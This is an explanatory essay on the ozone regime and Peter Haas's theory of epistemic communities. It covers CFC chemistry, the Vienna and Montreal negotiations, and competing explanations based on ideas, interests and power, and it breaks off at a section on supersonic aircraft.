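# Epistemic communities and science-policy networks in the ozone regime

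## What was decided about CFCs, and what is there to explain?

The ozone regime is the set of agreements and institutions through which governments control chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Its agreements are the Vienna Convention of 1985, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Protocol's later amendments. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that the parties had phased out 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances by 2017. Scholars of international relations study the regime as a test of how far scientific experts can influence states. The political scientist Peter Haas argued that a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and officials, which he called an epistemic community, changed what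 governments took their interests to be. Other scholars explain the same agreements without giving experts much of a role.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes fatal, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Manufacturers also used them to blow foam and as solvents. Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, noted that the two most common CFCs are chemically inert and barely dissolve in water, so little in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine reacts with ozone (O₃) to form chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free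 oxygen atom, which yields more O₂ and frees the chlorine to react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to teaching notes at Columbia University. Ozone screens out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

### Chronology, 1974 to 1990

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis in *Nature* in 1974. *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* presented a chemical argument; nobody had yet observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland nevertheless held a press conference to call for a ban on CFC spray cans, and warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Aerosol manufacturers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements against the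 science. But a few firms, beginning with SC Johnson, sold CFC-free products, which turned out to be cheaper.

Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had already switched away from CFCs by the time American regulators banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. (Some authors date the ban to 1977.) Canada and Sweden also enacted bans. In 1980, the member states of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed on what a British minister later described to Parliament as "precautionary measures" (Hansard, 1987). Most of Europe, however, went on using CFCs in spray cans.

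In March 1985 thirty-four countries concluded a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate in research, observation and exchanging information, and in general terms to adopt policies against harm to the ozone layer. It set no limits on CFCs, which appeared only in an annex listing substances thought capable of altering the layer. American negotiators had wanted a general ban on aerosol uses, but those talks had failed.

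Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every southern spring. Instruments at several stations had registered a drop of about 20 per cent in 1981, but none of the teams published it at the time. Japanese scientists were the first to report the seasonal loss but did not grasp its significance. Farman's team recognized its significance and blamed CFCs, though Andersen and colleagues point out that the team had no proof of the cause. The ozone loss came as a complete surprise, and its discovery changed how people pictured the problem. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) describes the earlier image as a fabric slowly wearing thin; after 1985 people pictured an "ozone hole".

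Negotiations on a protocol to the Convention opened in Geneva in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987, when twenty-four countries and the European Community signed. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the full terms. Each industrialised party had to freeze its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. The same steps applied to production, with a margin of 10 to 15 per cent for supplying developing countries and for moving output between producers. The protocol weighted each chemical by its estimated power to deplete ozone, so a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. For halons, related bromine compounds used to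 put out fires, it required only a freeze, from 1992.

Several other provisions shaped what happened later:

- Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per head could delay compliance by ten years.
- Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from states outside the treaty within a year of its entry into force.
- Expert panels would review the evidence before the parties reassessed the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
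- On the basis of such a review the parties could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority represented at least half of their total consumption. The decision would bind everyone, including those who had voted against it.

The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. Eighteen months later, in London, the parties used the power to tighten it. The new schedule is in the *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the talks. CFCs were to fall to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero from 2000. Halons were also to be phased out by 2000, except for essential uses. A separate amendment, which needed ratification, extended the controls to more chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The deadline for carbon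 tetrachloride was 2000, and the IEA's *Montreal Protocol* gives a final date of 2005 for methyl chloroform. The parties also set up a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would incur. The fund mattered because India and China, which together had more than a third of the world's population, were still outside the treaty. At the end of the meeting, both delegations said they would recommend the amended text to their governments.

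### Opening positions and the compromise

The United States and the European Community together accounted for about three-quarters of world production and consumption, according to an estimate in the US State Department's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, so no treaty could work without both. They began far apart. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that in Geneva the American delegate proposed a freeze at or near current levels, then scheduled reductions that "might amount to as much as 95%", with regular reviews of the science. The Community's delegate suggested a cap on production of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, with a continuing review but no schedule of cuts. The previous month, European environment ministers had told their negotiators to start from the view that existing Community measures were "intrinsically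 sound", as the British minister William Waldegrave put it in Hansard (1987).

| | United States, opening position | European Community, opening position | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Freeze at or near current levels | Production cap, possibly at 1986 levels | Freeze at 1986 levels |
| Later cuts | Scheduled, perhaps as far as 95% | None scheduled; review of the evidence | 20%, then 50% |
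| Chemicals | The most ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine compounds together | CFC-11 and CFC-12, others possibly later | Five CFCs; freeze only for three halons |
| Quantity limited | Production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed | Production | Both production and consumption |

The Community moved towards stricter controls in stages. At the second session, in Vienna in February 1987, it supported an early freeze and conceded that "some reduction in production could be a desirable precautionary measure", according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). By the third session, in April, it was proposing an automatic 20 per cent cut after the freeze. It defended this figure as the strictest that the largest number of countries would accept, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) for that session. In May it agreed to consider a further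 cut of 30 per cent.

Negotiators now disagreed as much about whether that further cut should happen by default as about its size. The Community and Japan wanted it to take effect only if a majority of parties voted for it after a scientific review. Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand wanted it to take effect unless two-thirds voted to stop it, which would give industry a firmer reason to develop substitutes. A late draft circulated by UNEP still left open whether the halving should come eight or ten years after the treaty entered into force. The final text took the second approach, so the cut to 50 per cent would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

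Negotiators also disagreed about which quantity to limit. The Community argued that production limits were the easiest to enforce, since CFCs that are never made can't be emitted. One delegate objected in Geneva that a production freeze would give existing producers a monopoly. The Protocol limited both production and consumption, and it let the Community's member states meet the consumption limits jointly, as the Community had insisted.

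The American figure of 95 per cent was an outer limit that depended on later reviews, so the 50 per cent cut should not be read as the midpoint between two bids. By the summer of 1987 the administration was divided over much smaller cuts. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a briefing by the chief American negotiator, shows that the Interior Department and the White House science office opposed anything beyond 20 per cent. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were by then fighting to keep the two-step cut of 50 per cent. The main thing to explain is therefore why the Europeans moved as far as they did, and the second is why the American position held.

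### The puzzle

Governments usually find it hard to accept costs now for distant benefits that every country will share. With CFCs, they did so before scientists could tell them how large the damage would be or what was causing the damage over Antarctica. When the State Department authorised the negotiations in November 1986, its officials wrote that the science was too uncertain to show conclusively what level of emissions was safe. In April 1987 the West German delegate conceded that nobody had established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and effects on human health, but argued that proof would probably come too late to be useful. His American counterpart had argued similarly in Vienna that engineers build safeguards into a bridge without first proving that it will collapse.

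There was some agreement among scientists by then, though it did not determine the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had worried after the Vienna session that European and American delegates had left with quite different predictions. In April 1987 UNEP brought the leading modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to run their models on the same scenarios. The results were close, and Tolba told the negotiators that scientific dissent was no longer a ground for opposing action. But the agreed forecast was mild. The modellers predicted that a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050. Governments that trusted this forecast and expected every country to join could have stopped at the freeze. They had reason to distrust it, though, because scientists had not anticipated the Antarctic ozone hole at all. In the Los Angeles Times article *46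 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, Rowland said that "the hole changed everything" because it convinced governments that there was a problem.

The costs were uncertain too. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in June 1987 that American industry could probably absorb a 20 per cent cut with existing products, but that the further 30 per cent would require new substitutes. An expert team for the EPA estimated that year that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. Grundmann judges in retrospect that substitutes arrived cheaply and disruption was minimal, but negotiators in 1987 could not count on that outcome.

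The main thing to explain is why so many participants changed their minds. In September 1986 the main association of American CFC producers and users dropped its total opposition to controls, and DuPont, the largest producer, later supported a phase-out. The Community's position changed the most. Its ministers had called the existing rules sound less than four years before the London meeting of June 1990. At that meeting it sought a 50 per cent cut by 1991–92 and a complete phase-out by 1997, or at least before 2000 (Hansard 1990). The European Commission then complained that it had only "reluctantly accepted" the slower schedule adopted there.

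The reversals of 1990 are easier to understand than those of 1987 because the evidence had changed in between. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told the London meeting that an assessment in 1988 and 1989 had confirmed CFCs as the cause of the Antarctic losses and had found measurable declines over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. The negotiators in Montreal did not have that assessment, so scientific proof may explain the 1990 agreement but not the 1987 one.

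Scholars have offered three kinds of explanation. In those based on ideas, experts and how they presented the evidence changed what officials believed about CFCs, and so what governments wanted. In those based on interests, each state's position depended on the harm it expected and on its abatement cost, meaning what it would give up by using or producing less of the chemicals. In those based on power, the outcome depended on the ability of strong states and large firms, above all the United States and a few chemical companies, to impose or block terms.

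The same fact can often support all three explanations. Benedick reported that West Germany and Japan had told Washington that high-level American approaches had influenced them to rethink their positions. An American envoy might have changed minds with evidence about chlorine, an argument about costs, or the prospect of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. The 1978 aerosol ban is just as ambiguous. It began with a warning from scientists, but it also left American producers complaining that European rivals had an unfair advantage. Grundmann suggests that the American producers' wish for equal rules may explain why they came to accept international controls.

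## What is an epistemic community, and how could one change what a state wants?

The best-known explanation based on ideas is *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992). Peter Haas's paper introduced a special issue of the journal *International Organization* that covered nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid, banking rules and other subjects, and included his own study of the ozone negotiations. Officials often have to take a position on a problem whose technical side they do not understand, so they cannot easily tell what their country's interests are. Haas argued that they turn to specialists, and that how the specialists represent the problem affects what the government comes to want.

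### Four shared features

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things. An imaginary network of doctors, chemists and engineers who want governments to take lead out of petrol can illustrate them:

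- They hold the same principled beliefs, meaning value judgements that give them a reason to act. In the example, members think it wrong to let children come to lasting harm for the sake of cheaper fuel.
- They hold the same causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what an action would do about it. Members think that lead from exhaust fumes gets into children's blood and damages their brains, and that unleaded petrol would reduce the damage.
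- They share notions of validity, which are tests of what counts as knowledge. Members accept blood measurements from comparable groups of children as evidence, and would revise their estimates if better measurements came out differently.
- They have a common policy enterprise, a set of practical activities directed at the problem in the belief that people will be better off as a result. Members draft fuel standards, testify to legislatures and advise ministries on how refineries could comply.

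Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, meet formally or live in different countries. But Haas expected a transnational community to have stronger and longer-lasting influence than a national one.

Scholars have often used the term more loosely. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 publications that cited Haas's introduction and concluded that their authors rarely identified a community by its four kinds of belief. More often they used the term for any group of experts who give policy advice. By that definition, an epistemic community exists wherever a government consults scientists, so finding one in the ozone talks would explain very little.

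### Ancestry

The term is older than Haas's theory. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with its first use, in 1968, and traces the idea back to the 1930s. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck described "thought collectives", groups whose members have a common style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that the members of a scientific community work within a shared paradigm, a set of beliefs and standards of method. In 1975 the political scientist John Ruggie borrowed Michel Foucault's word *episteme* for a dominant way of looking at social reality, and wrote of epistemic communities forming around one. Haas used the term more narrowly, for "a concrete collection of individuals", usually a small one. A historian can list such people, find out what they believed and follow what they did, which is much harder to do for an outlook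 common to a whole society.

Ernst Haas, Peter's father, had brought the concept into international relations to study groups of scientists. He described communities whose members believe in tests of reality that reach beyond the community. Peter Haas required only tests of validity that members agree on among themselves, because he doubted that outsiders could identify or judge them. His theory is therefore about influence. He accepted that experts can agree on something false, and they might persuade governments of it.

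### Telling epistemic communities from other groups

Many other groups try to influence technical policy. Haas sorted them with two grids, which the table combines. One covers the beliefs that members share, and the other covers whether they have an agreed body of knowledge and common interests, by which he meant a common policy enterprise.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Body of knowledge | Policy enterprise |
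|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

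Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods and a body of knowledge but want different things. A subgroup such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community if its members worked steadily on a definite set of projects that reflected their views. In Haas's account, government agencies act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may take jobs in an agency and use its power, but for their own policy enterprise.

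Experts are hardest to distinguish from campaigners, because both may ask for the same thing. M. J. Peterson's article on whaling in the special issue distinguished cetologists, the biologists who study whales, from environmental lobbyists and whaling industry managers. Haas expected the difference to appear when evidence went against the group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In a 1990 passage quoted by Dunlop, he had written that the community's members would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". If careful surveys found that children beside busy roads had no more lead in their blood than other children, the imaginary network would have to stop recommending unleaded petrol until it understood why, but a campaign against motor traffic could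 switch to complaining about noise.

This prediction is hard to test because Haas also allowed that members may respond to new information with intense internal debate and emerge with a refined consensus. He did not say when refining a belief becomes abandoning it. The prediction also becomes circular if a scholar reclassifies every group that refuses to withdraw as an interest group, since no evidence can then count against it. Haas's introduction gives a few examples of experts who put evidence before their own sympathies. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. Neither example involves a community withdrawing its advice.

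### From uncertainty to lasting policy

Haas named three main dynamics: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. He used "uncertainty" to mean that officials do not know how some physical or social process works, or what would follow if they interfered with it, rather than that governments are unsure of one another's intentions. Officials can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. They may not notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy reveals it. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when a finding reaches the news and alarms the public and ministers at the same time. Under uncertainty, leaders also can't tell who their allies will be or which position will help them keep power, and established procedures may stop working.

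Officials then look for advice. By the time Haas was writing, far more of them could ask for it. He cites figures showing that around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 850 ministries between them, and by 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Some officials consult experts only to get support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to share the blame if it fails. Haas thought that these experts might still move policy towards goals the politicians had not intended.

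The experts respond by interpreting the problem for officials. They explain what causes it, what different choices would probably lead to, how it is connected with other problems, and in some cases who would win and lose. They also tell officials which options will not work. Politicians still make the final choice, but perhaps from a shorter list. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

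Officials use this interpretation to form a view of what their country should seek. The experts may tell them directly, or may draw attention to some aspect of the problem and leave officials to work out what to seek. Cross summarises an example from the special issue, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's study of trade in services. Governments had not thought of services as part of trade policy and regarded opening these markets as risky. A community of specialists persuaded them that the public would benefit, and governments included services in negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

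Experts gain firmer influence over policy when they take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations. Haas had already made this argument in *Do regimes matter?* (1989), a study of the Mediterranean Action Plan, through which governments coordinated efforts against marine pollution. He found that the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new objectives. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, quote his judgement that persuasion accounted for only "a small amount" of the plan's broadened scope. National compliance came from the power the experts had acquired. Governments changed course more because people who already held the experts' views gained authority inside government than because officials were persuaded.

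The ideas spread to other states in two ways. Experts meet at conferences, publish in the same journals and do research together, so colleagues abroad come to hold the same views and promote them to their own governments. A government that has already changed its position can also influence other governments. During negotiations, experts may help by proposing formulas that reconcile conflicting demands.

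Adler and Haas (1992) argued in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, the conclusion to the special issue, that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create. Organisations seldom reconsider old choices without a crisis. Haas mentions that in the 1970s the Norwegian oil ministry reused its tanker safety regulations for offshore rigs. Cooperation might therefore continue after the strong states that once enforced it had lost the power to do so. But according to Hasenclever and colleagues, Haas later argued that a community that loses its consensus may also lose its influence, and that the regime it defends may even collapse.

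### Interests as something to explain

Most theories of international agreements assume that states already know what they want. For the interest-based theorists whom Hasenclever and colleagues review, states are mainly uncertain about what other states intend and whether they will keep their promises, and better monitoring would reduce that uncertainty. Monitoring would not help the officials in Haas's theory, who are unsure what their own decisions will lead to and need someone to explain the chemistry. Power-based theorists are more willing to accept that interests can change, since a strong state may be able to alter what its opponents prefer, but they attribute such changes to threats, rewards and control over who takes part.

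Haas meant to add to these theories. He assumed that states pursue power and wealth and also try to reduce uncertainty. How much he added depends on what it means to change an interest. Hasenclever and colleagues use Joseph Nye's distinction between simple learning, in which a government finds a new way to reach an old goal, and complex learning, in which it adopts a new goal. A government that has always wanted to prevent cancer may start to support limits on CFCs when it learns that they will cause more of it. An interest-based theorist can easily accept this, because the expected harm has risen and the goal is the same. The theorist would find it harder to explain why a government began to care about people living a century from now, although its wealth and power had not changed.

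Haas claimed that experts can cause both kinds of change. Only complex learning would seriously challenge the rival theories, but simple learning also matters. When interest-based theories explain a state's action by the harm it expected, they usually take for granted that somebody estimated the harm and that officials believed the estimate. Haas's approach can explain where the estimate came from, even if the government's goals never changed. For this reason Hasenclever and colleagues class it as "weak cognitivism", an approach that fills a gap in interest-based theories without overturning them.

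### Limits on the experts' influence

Haas concluded that networks of experts can influence the form of particular policies, but that the international distribution of power strongly conditions how far states follow them. He drew partly on John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the post-war economic order, in which experts could agree only on questions removed from the "political whirl". Adler and Haas likewise wrote that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts have helped to create. Evidence that the United States pressed other countries hard over CFCs therefore fits both Haas's theory and a power-based one. Choosing between the two theories requires knowing how Washington arrived at its position.

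Experts also lose influence when they disagree. Haas wrote that if the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into factions, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had only slight and temporary effects. Even agreement may not be enough, since states have responded differently to the same expert evidence. Agreement does not always favour a treaty, either. When governments tried to coordinate their commodity policies, the emerging consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

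James Sebenius, who contributed a commentary to the special issue, doubted that experts win by authority alone. As Dunlop summarises his argument, a community starts with a "natural coalition" of people who share its beliefs and has to bargain with others to turn it into a "winning coalition". If so, experts may get what they want into a treaty by striking deals with people who never accepted their reasoning.

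Experts may also bring their own politics or national outlook to the advice they give. Haas admitted that prior social conditioning affects technical advice, but he denied that it is permanent or affects all advice in the same way. Later survey data give this objection some support. Dunlop cites a 2007 study by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union varied with their place on the left–right spectrum and their national context.

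## What did Peter Haas say the ozone scientists achieved?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), an article in the same issue of *International Organization*, Haas applied his theory to ozone. He argued that members of the epistemic community gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies. In doing so, they affected when controls came and how strict they were. Haas thought their most important effect was indirect. They influenced the United States government and DuPont, whose actions changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms made their decisions.

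When Haas summarised his own argument, he credited people, whose methods ranged from "the persuasion of individuals to the capture of various decision-making channels", and did not mention an agreed report. Other writers sometimes attribute a simpler argument to him. Grundmann lists him among those who explain the Montreal Protocol by unified scientific assessments, which let science "speak with one voice" and pushed sceptics aside. On Haas's own account, evidence that scientists still disagreed in 1987 would weaken his case without refuting it, since a well-placed group can get its way before everyone else in the field is convinced.

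### The evidence

Haas presented an early version of his article to the American Political Science Association in September 1988, a year after the Montreal meeting. The published version draws on more than thirty-five interviews he held between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He also used files from UNEP and the State Department, congressional hearings, scientific papers and many press reports. He thanked Nigel Haigh and Martin Holdgate, a former chief scientist at Britain's Department of the Environment, for correcting his account. Haigh explained some of the European Community's decisions to him.

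Some of this material dates from the time of the events, including State Department papers from November 1986 and February 1987 that record the American position before the first and second negotiating sessions. But the interviews all took place after governments had signed the treaty, when people had reason to claim a share in its success.

Haas's interviews also covered some countries better than others. He did not name West Germany, Japan or Brussels, the seat of the European Commission, among the places where he held them. He cited published reports on West Germany, such as a May 1987 *Nature* article about its effort to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Only five of his notes cite his own interviews, so readers can't tell what most of the other people he interviewed told him. The interviews cited were with a scientist at a non-governmental organisation, a State Department official, officials at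 the Interior Department and the White House budget office, executives of DuPont, and Holdgate.

### Members and their beliefs

UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart from the Belgian university, names fourteen members "according to Peter Haas". Nine were researchers:

- Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina at the University of California, Irvine
- Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan and Richard Stolarski at NASA, who had published their own paper on chlorine in the stratosphere in 1974
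- Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy at Harvard
- Robert Watson, a British atmospheric physicist at NASA
- Paul Crutzen at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany
- Joseph Farman at the British Antarctic Survey

The other five were officials. Mostafa Tolba and Peter Usher worked for UNEP, Lee Thomas was head of the EPA, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick were at the State Department. The chart also includes unnamed staff from two EPA offices. (Scholars dispute whether diplomats belong on such a list at all.)

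Ten of the fourteen members worked in the United States. The only two in Europe were at research institutes, not in a ministry or the Commission. The community could therefore use official positions to steer policy in Washington and at UNEP, but not in London, Paris or Bonn. To influence European governments, its members had to persuade them from outside or change the conditions those governments faced.

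The members' shared causal belief was that CFC emissions were depleting the ozone layer, and their policy aim was to restrict those emissions. McElroy expressed both in congressional testimony in October 1987. He said there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible for the change over Antarctica, and he called for immediate additional cuts. He testified a month after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so his testimony is poor evidence of what members believed during the negotiations. However, Rowland and Molina had been calling for a ban on CFC spray cans since 1974.

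The case of James Lovelock, the British scientist who first measured CFCs in the atmosphere, shows how much depends on the causal belief. Maxwell (1997) recounts that Rowland and Molina started from his finding that nearly all the CFCs released by then, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. But Lovelock assumed the compounds were inert and harmless, as Haas notes, and valued them as an indicator for his equipment. Lovelock, who had the measurements but not the theory, is not on the list.

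The value judgement was that governments should prevent the damage rather than wait for it. Haas cites a January 1988 newspaper article by Benedick titled "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster".

To test knowledge claims, members relied heavily on computer models of stratospheric chemistry. Haas reports that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 of these or fewer. Modellers projected ozone concentrations over a hundred years, and analysts used the projections to estimate harm to public health. The estimates depended on how fast the use of CFCs would grow, which chemistry could not predict. If emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the projected health effects were 90 per cent greater than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Members who agreed completely about chlorine could therefore still have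 disagreed about how much harm to expect.

Haas attributed the tension between the community and its opponents to the opponents' inability to grasp the complexities of the research and modelling. But in the same note, he quotes the scientist from the non-governmental organisation, who had described the opponents to him as "Martians … with a different standard of values". That description fits at least as well with another explanation, that the opponents may have understood the models and rejected the policy because their values differed.

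### Four direct effects

Of the community's direct effects, gathering and spreading information is the easiest to confirm. Molina and Rowland's paper of June 1974 attracted little publicity until September, when they presented the hypothesis at the national conference of the American Chemical Society. A decade later, Watson did much of the work to assemble the evidence. He told Grundmann that "industry and other people" had been looking at the differences between existing studies and not at what they had in common (*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, 2002). Different bodies had produced six reports, and Watson led the effort to replace them with a single international assessment, first published in 1986. Grundmann accepts that officials used such reports to justify controls, but finds it far less clear that the reports led officials to adopt them.

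Persuasion is harder to show, because it requires evidence of what an official believed both before and after meeting the experts. In the introduction to the issue, Haas describes his method as comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The interviews with American officials for which he gives dates took place in March 1988, when those officials already knew how the negotiations had ended. Papers written during the negotiations can show that a department's position had changed, but they may not give the reason.

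In Haas's article, "capture" refers to members of the epistemic community using the offices through which decisions pass, rather than the usual sense of an industry taking control of its regulator. Who held which office is a matter of record. Benedick (2005), in testimony to a Senate committee, recalled that Secretary of State George Shultz and Negroponte made him chief negotiator in 1985. If Negroponte was a member, one member had helped to put another in charge of the American delegation. To prove that this changed the outcome, Haas would also need to show that a different negotiator would have acted differently. The disputes inside the administration are the best place to look for that evidence.

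Haas was cautious about the fourth effect, on the timing and strictness of controls, and said only that members "contributed" to it. In his introduction, he wrote that the community had framed the issue early for collective debate and helped to identify specific policies. That could explain why governments were discussing a schedule of CFC cuts at all, but not why they stopped at 50 per cent in Montreal, when McElroy wanted larger cuts within weeks of the agreement.

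### The indirect effect

The indirect claim holds only if the experts influenced the US government and DuPont, and these two then influenced everyone else. Haas cites different kinds of evidence for the two steps.

| Step | Evidence Haas cites | What he has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| American officials took up the community's aims | State Department papers, congressional testimony, interviews with officials | That the experts mattered more than Congress or complaints about unfair competition |
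| DuPont gave up CFCs because of the science | Interviews with executives, company statements, press reports | That DuPont would otherwise have carried on |
| Other governments moved because the United States had | UNEP records, press reports, Benedick's evidence to Congress | That American actions caused the change |
| Other firms moved because DuPont had | Press reports of European aerosol makers and British shops abandoning CFCs | That they were following DuPont and not their customers or regulators |

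The evidence on DuPont is more direct than that on other firms. Haas interviewed executives at its headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, in July 1988. He also cited a statement about recent findings by Mack McFarland, DuPont's principal science adviser on CFCs, so research could reach management through the company's own staff. Haas also cited a New York Times report of 26 March 1988 headlined "Science at Center Stage in DuPont Ozone Shift". In a later headline, the Times valued what DuPont was giving up at $600 million. Haas thought that CFCs might have contributed slightly more to profits than the figures suggested, because the plants were well established and needed little maintenance.

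DuPont's decision to abandon a profitable product after new scientific findings is weaker evidence for Haas than it appears. The executives were explaining a decision that reflected well on them, and they may also have expected regulation or hoped to profit from substitutes. DuPont also made the decision six months after governments had signed the Protocol, so it may help explain the complete phase-out agreed in London in 1990, but not the cuts agreed in Montreal. To explain those cuts, Haas needs the industry's earlier and more limited shift in 1986, when American producers stopped opposing all international controls.

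In the second half of the argument, unlike the first, decisions depend on the size of the American market or on DuPont's position within the industry. A French minister who thought the chlorine theory was nonsense would still have had to consider what would happen to French exports if the United States restricted imports. A chemical company that ignored the atmospheric models could still have worried that DuPont would be first to sell substitutes. DuPont's position was strong because there were so few producers. Robert Falkner, whom Grundmann quotes, counted five firms in four countries that dominated world production.

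Haas's own sources include evidence of this kind of pressure. Senators had introduced two bills in 1987 that threatened trade restrictions. Haas notes that at a hearing that May, Senator John Chafee asked whether his bills had helped in the negotiations for a strong treaty. Benedick, a member of the community, testified that they had.

Even direct persuasion in Europe depended partly on the American government. According to Grundmann, supporters of strict controls campaigned through American ambassadors, and American scientists travelled to other countries to argue the scientific case. In April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain American environmental groups, which had prompted television interviews and questions in Parliament. These groups shared the scientists' policy aim, but by Haas's definition they belonged to an interest group or a social movement. If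 they changed British policy, some of the credit that Haas gives to the epistemic community belongs to them.

The chance timing of who held the chair may also have mattered. The Community first drew up its positions in a committee of the previous, current and next chairs of its environment ministers, each of whom served for six months. Haas observes that when Britain was not one of the three, this smaller committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. A change of chair could therefore shift the Community's proposals even if no one had learned anything new about ozone.

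Haas could reply that he had always allowed for power, and that the experts may have supplied the purpose behind Washington's pressure. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the theory explains the American position much better than the European response. In *International Regime Formation*, a London School of Economics doctoral thesis covering events to the end of 1991, Rowlands concluded that such an agreement required scientific consensus but also tolerable costs at home and terms that were fair to poorer countries. If Rowlands is right, DuPont's work on substitutes may have influenced other governments mainly by making controls cheaper. Grundmann (1996), in *Mending the Ozone Layer*, treats the decisive process as a contest between two policy networks, which one won by attracting allies from the other. DuPont's reversal fits that account too, whether or not the company changed sides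 because of the science.

The indirect effect also makes Haas's comparison between countries harder to interpret. Ideally, he would compare governments that had access to the experts with otherwise similar governments that did not, and see which supported controls. But if the first government to act puts pressure on the rest, their later decisions are not independent evidence of the experts' influence. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, saw the same difficulty. He recalled that the American delegation had used the media to create public expectations that would push reluctant Europeans towards substantial cuts. In a passage that Grundmann quotes, Lang left it to later research to establish whether this outside pressure had made the Community more flexible, or whether Europeans had reassessed the threat themselves.

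## How did scientists and officials shape American ozone policy before 1987?

Haas's account of the other governments depends on how the United States reached its position. The research programmes behind that position began before the theory about CFCs. Congress had funded the first large study of the stratosphere because of a dispute about aircraft.

### Supersonic aircraft

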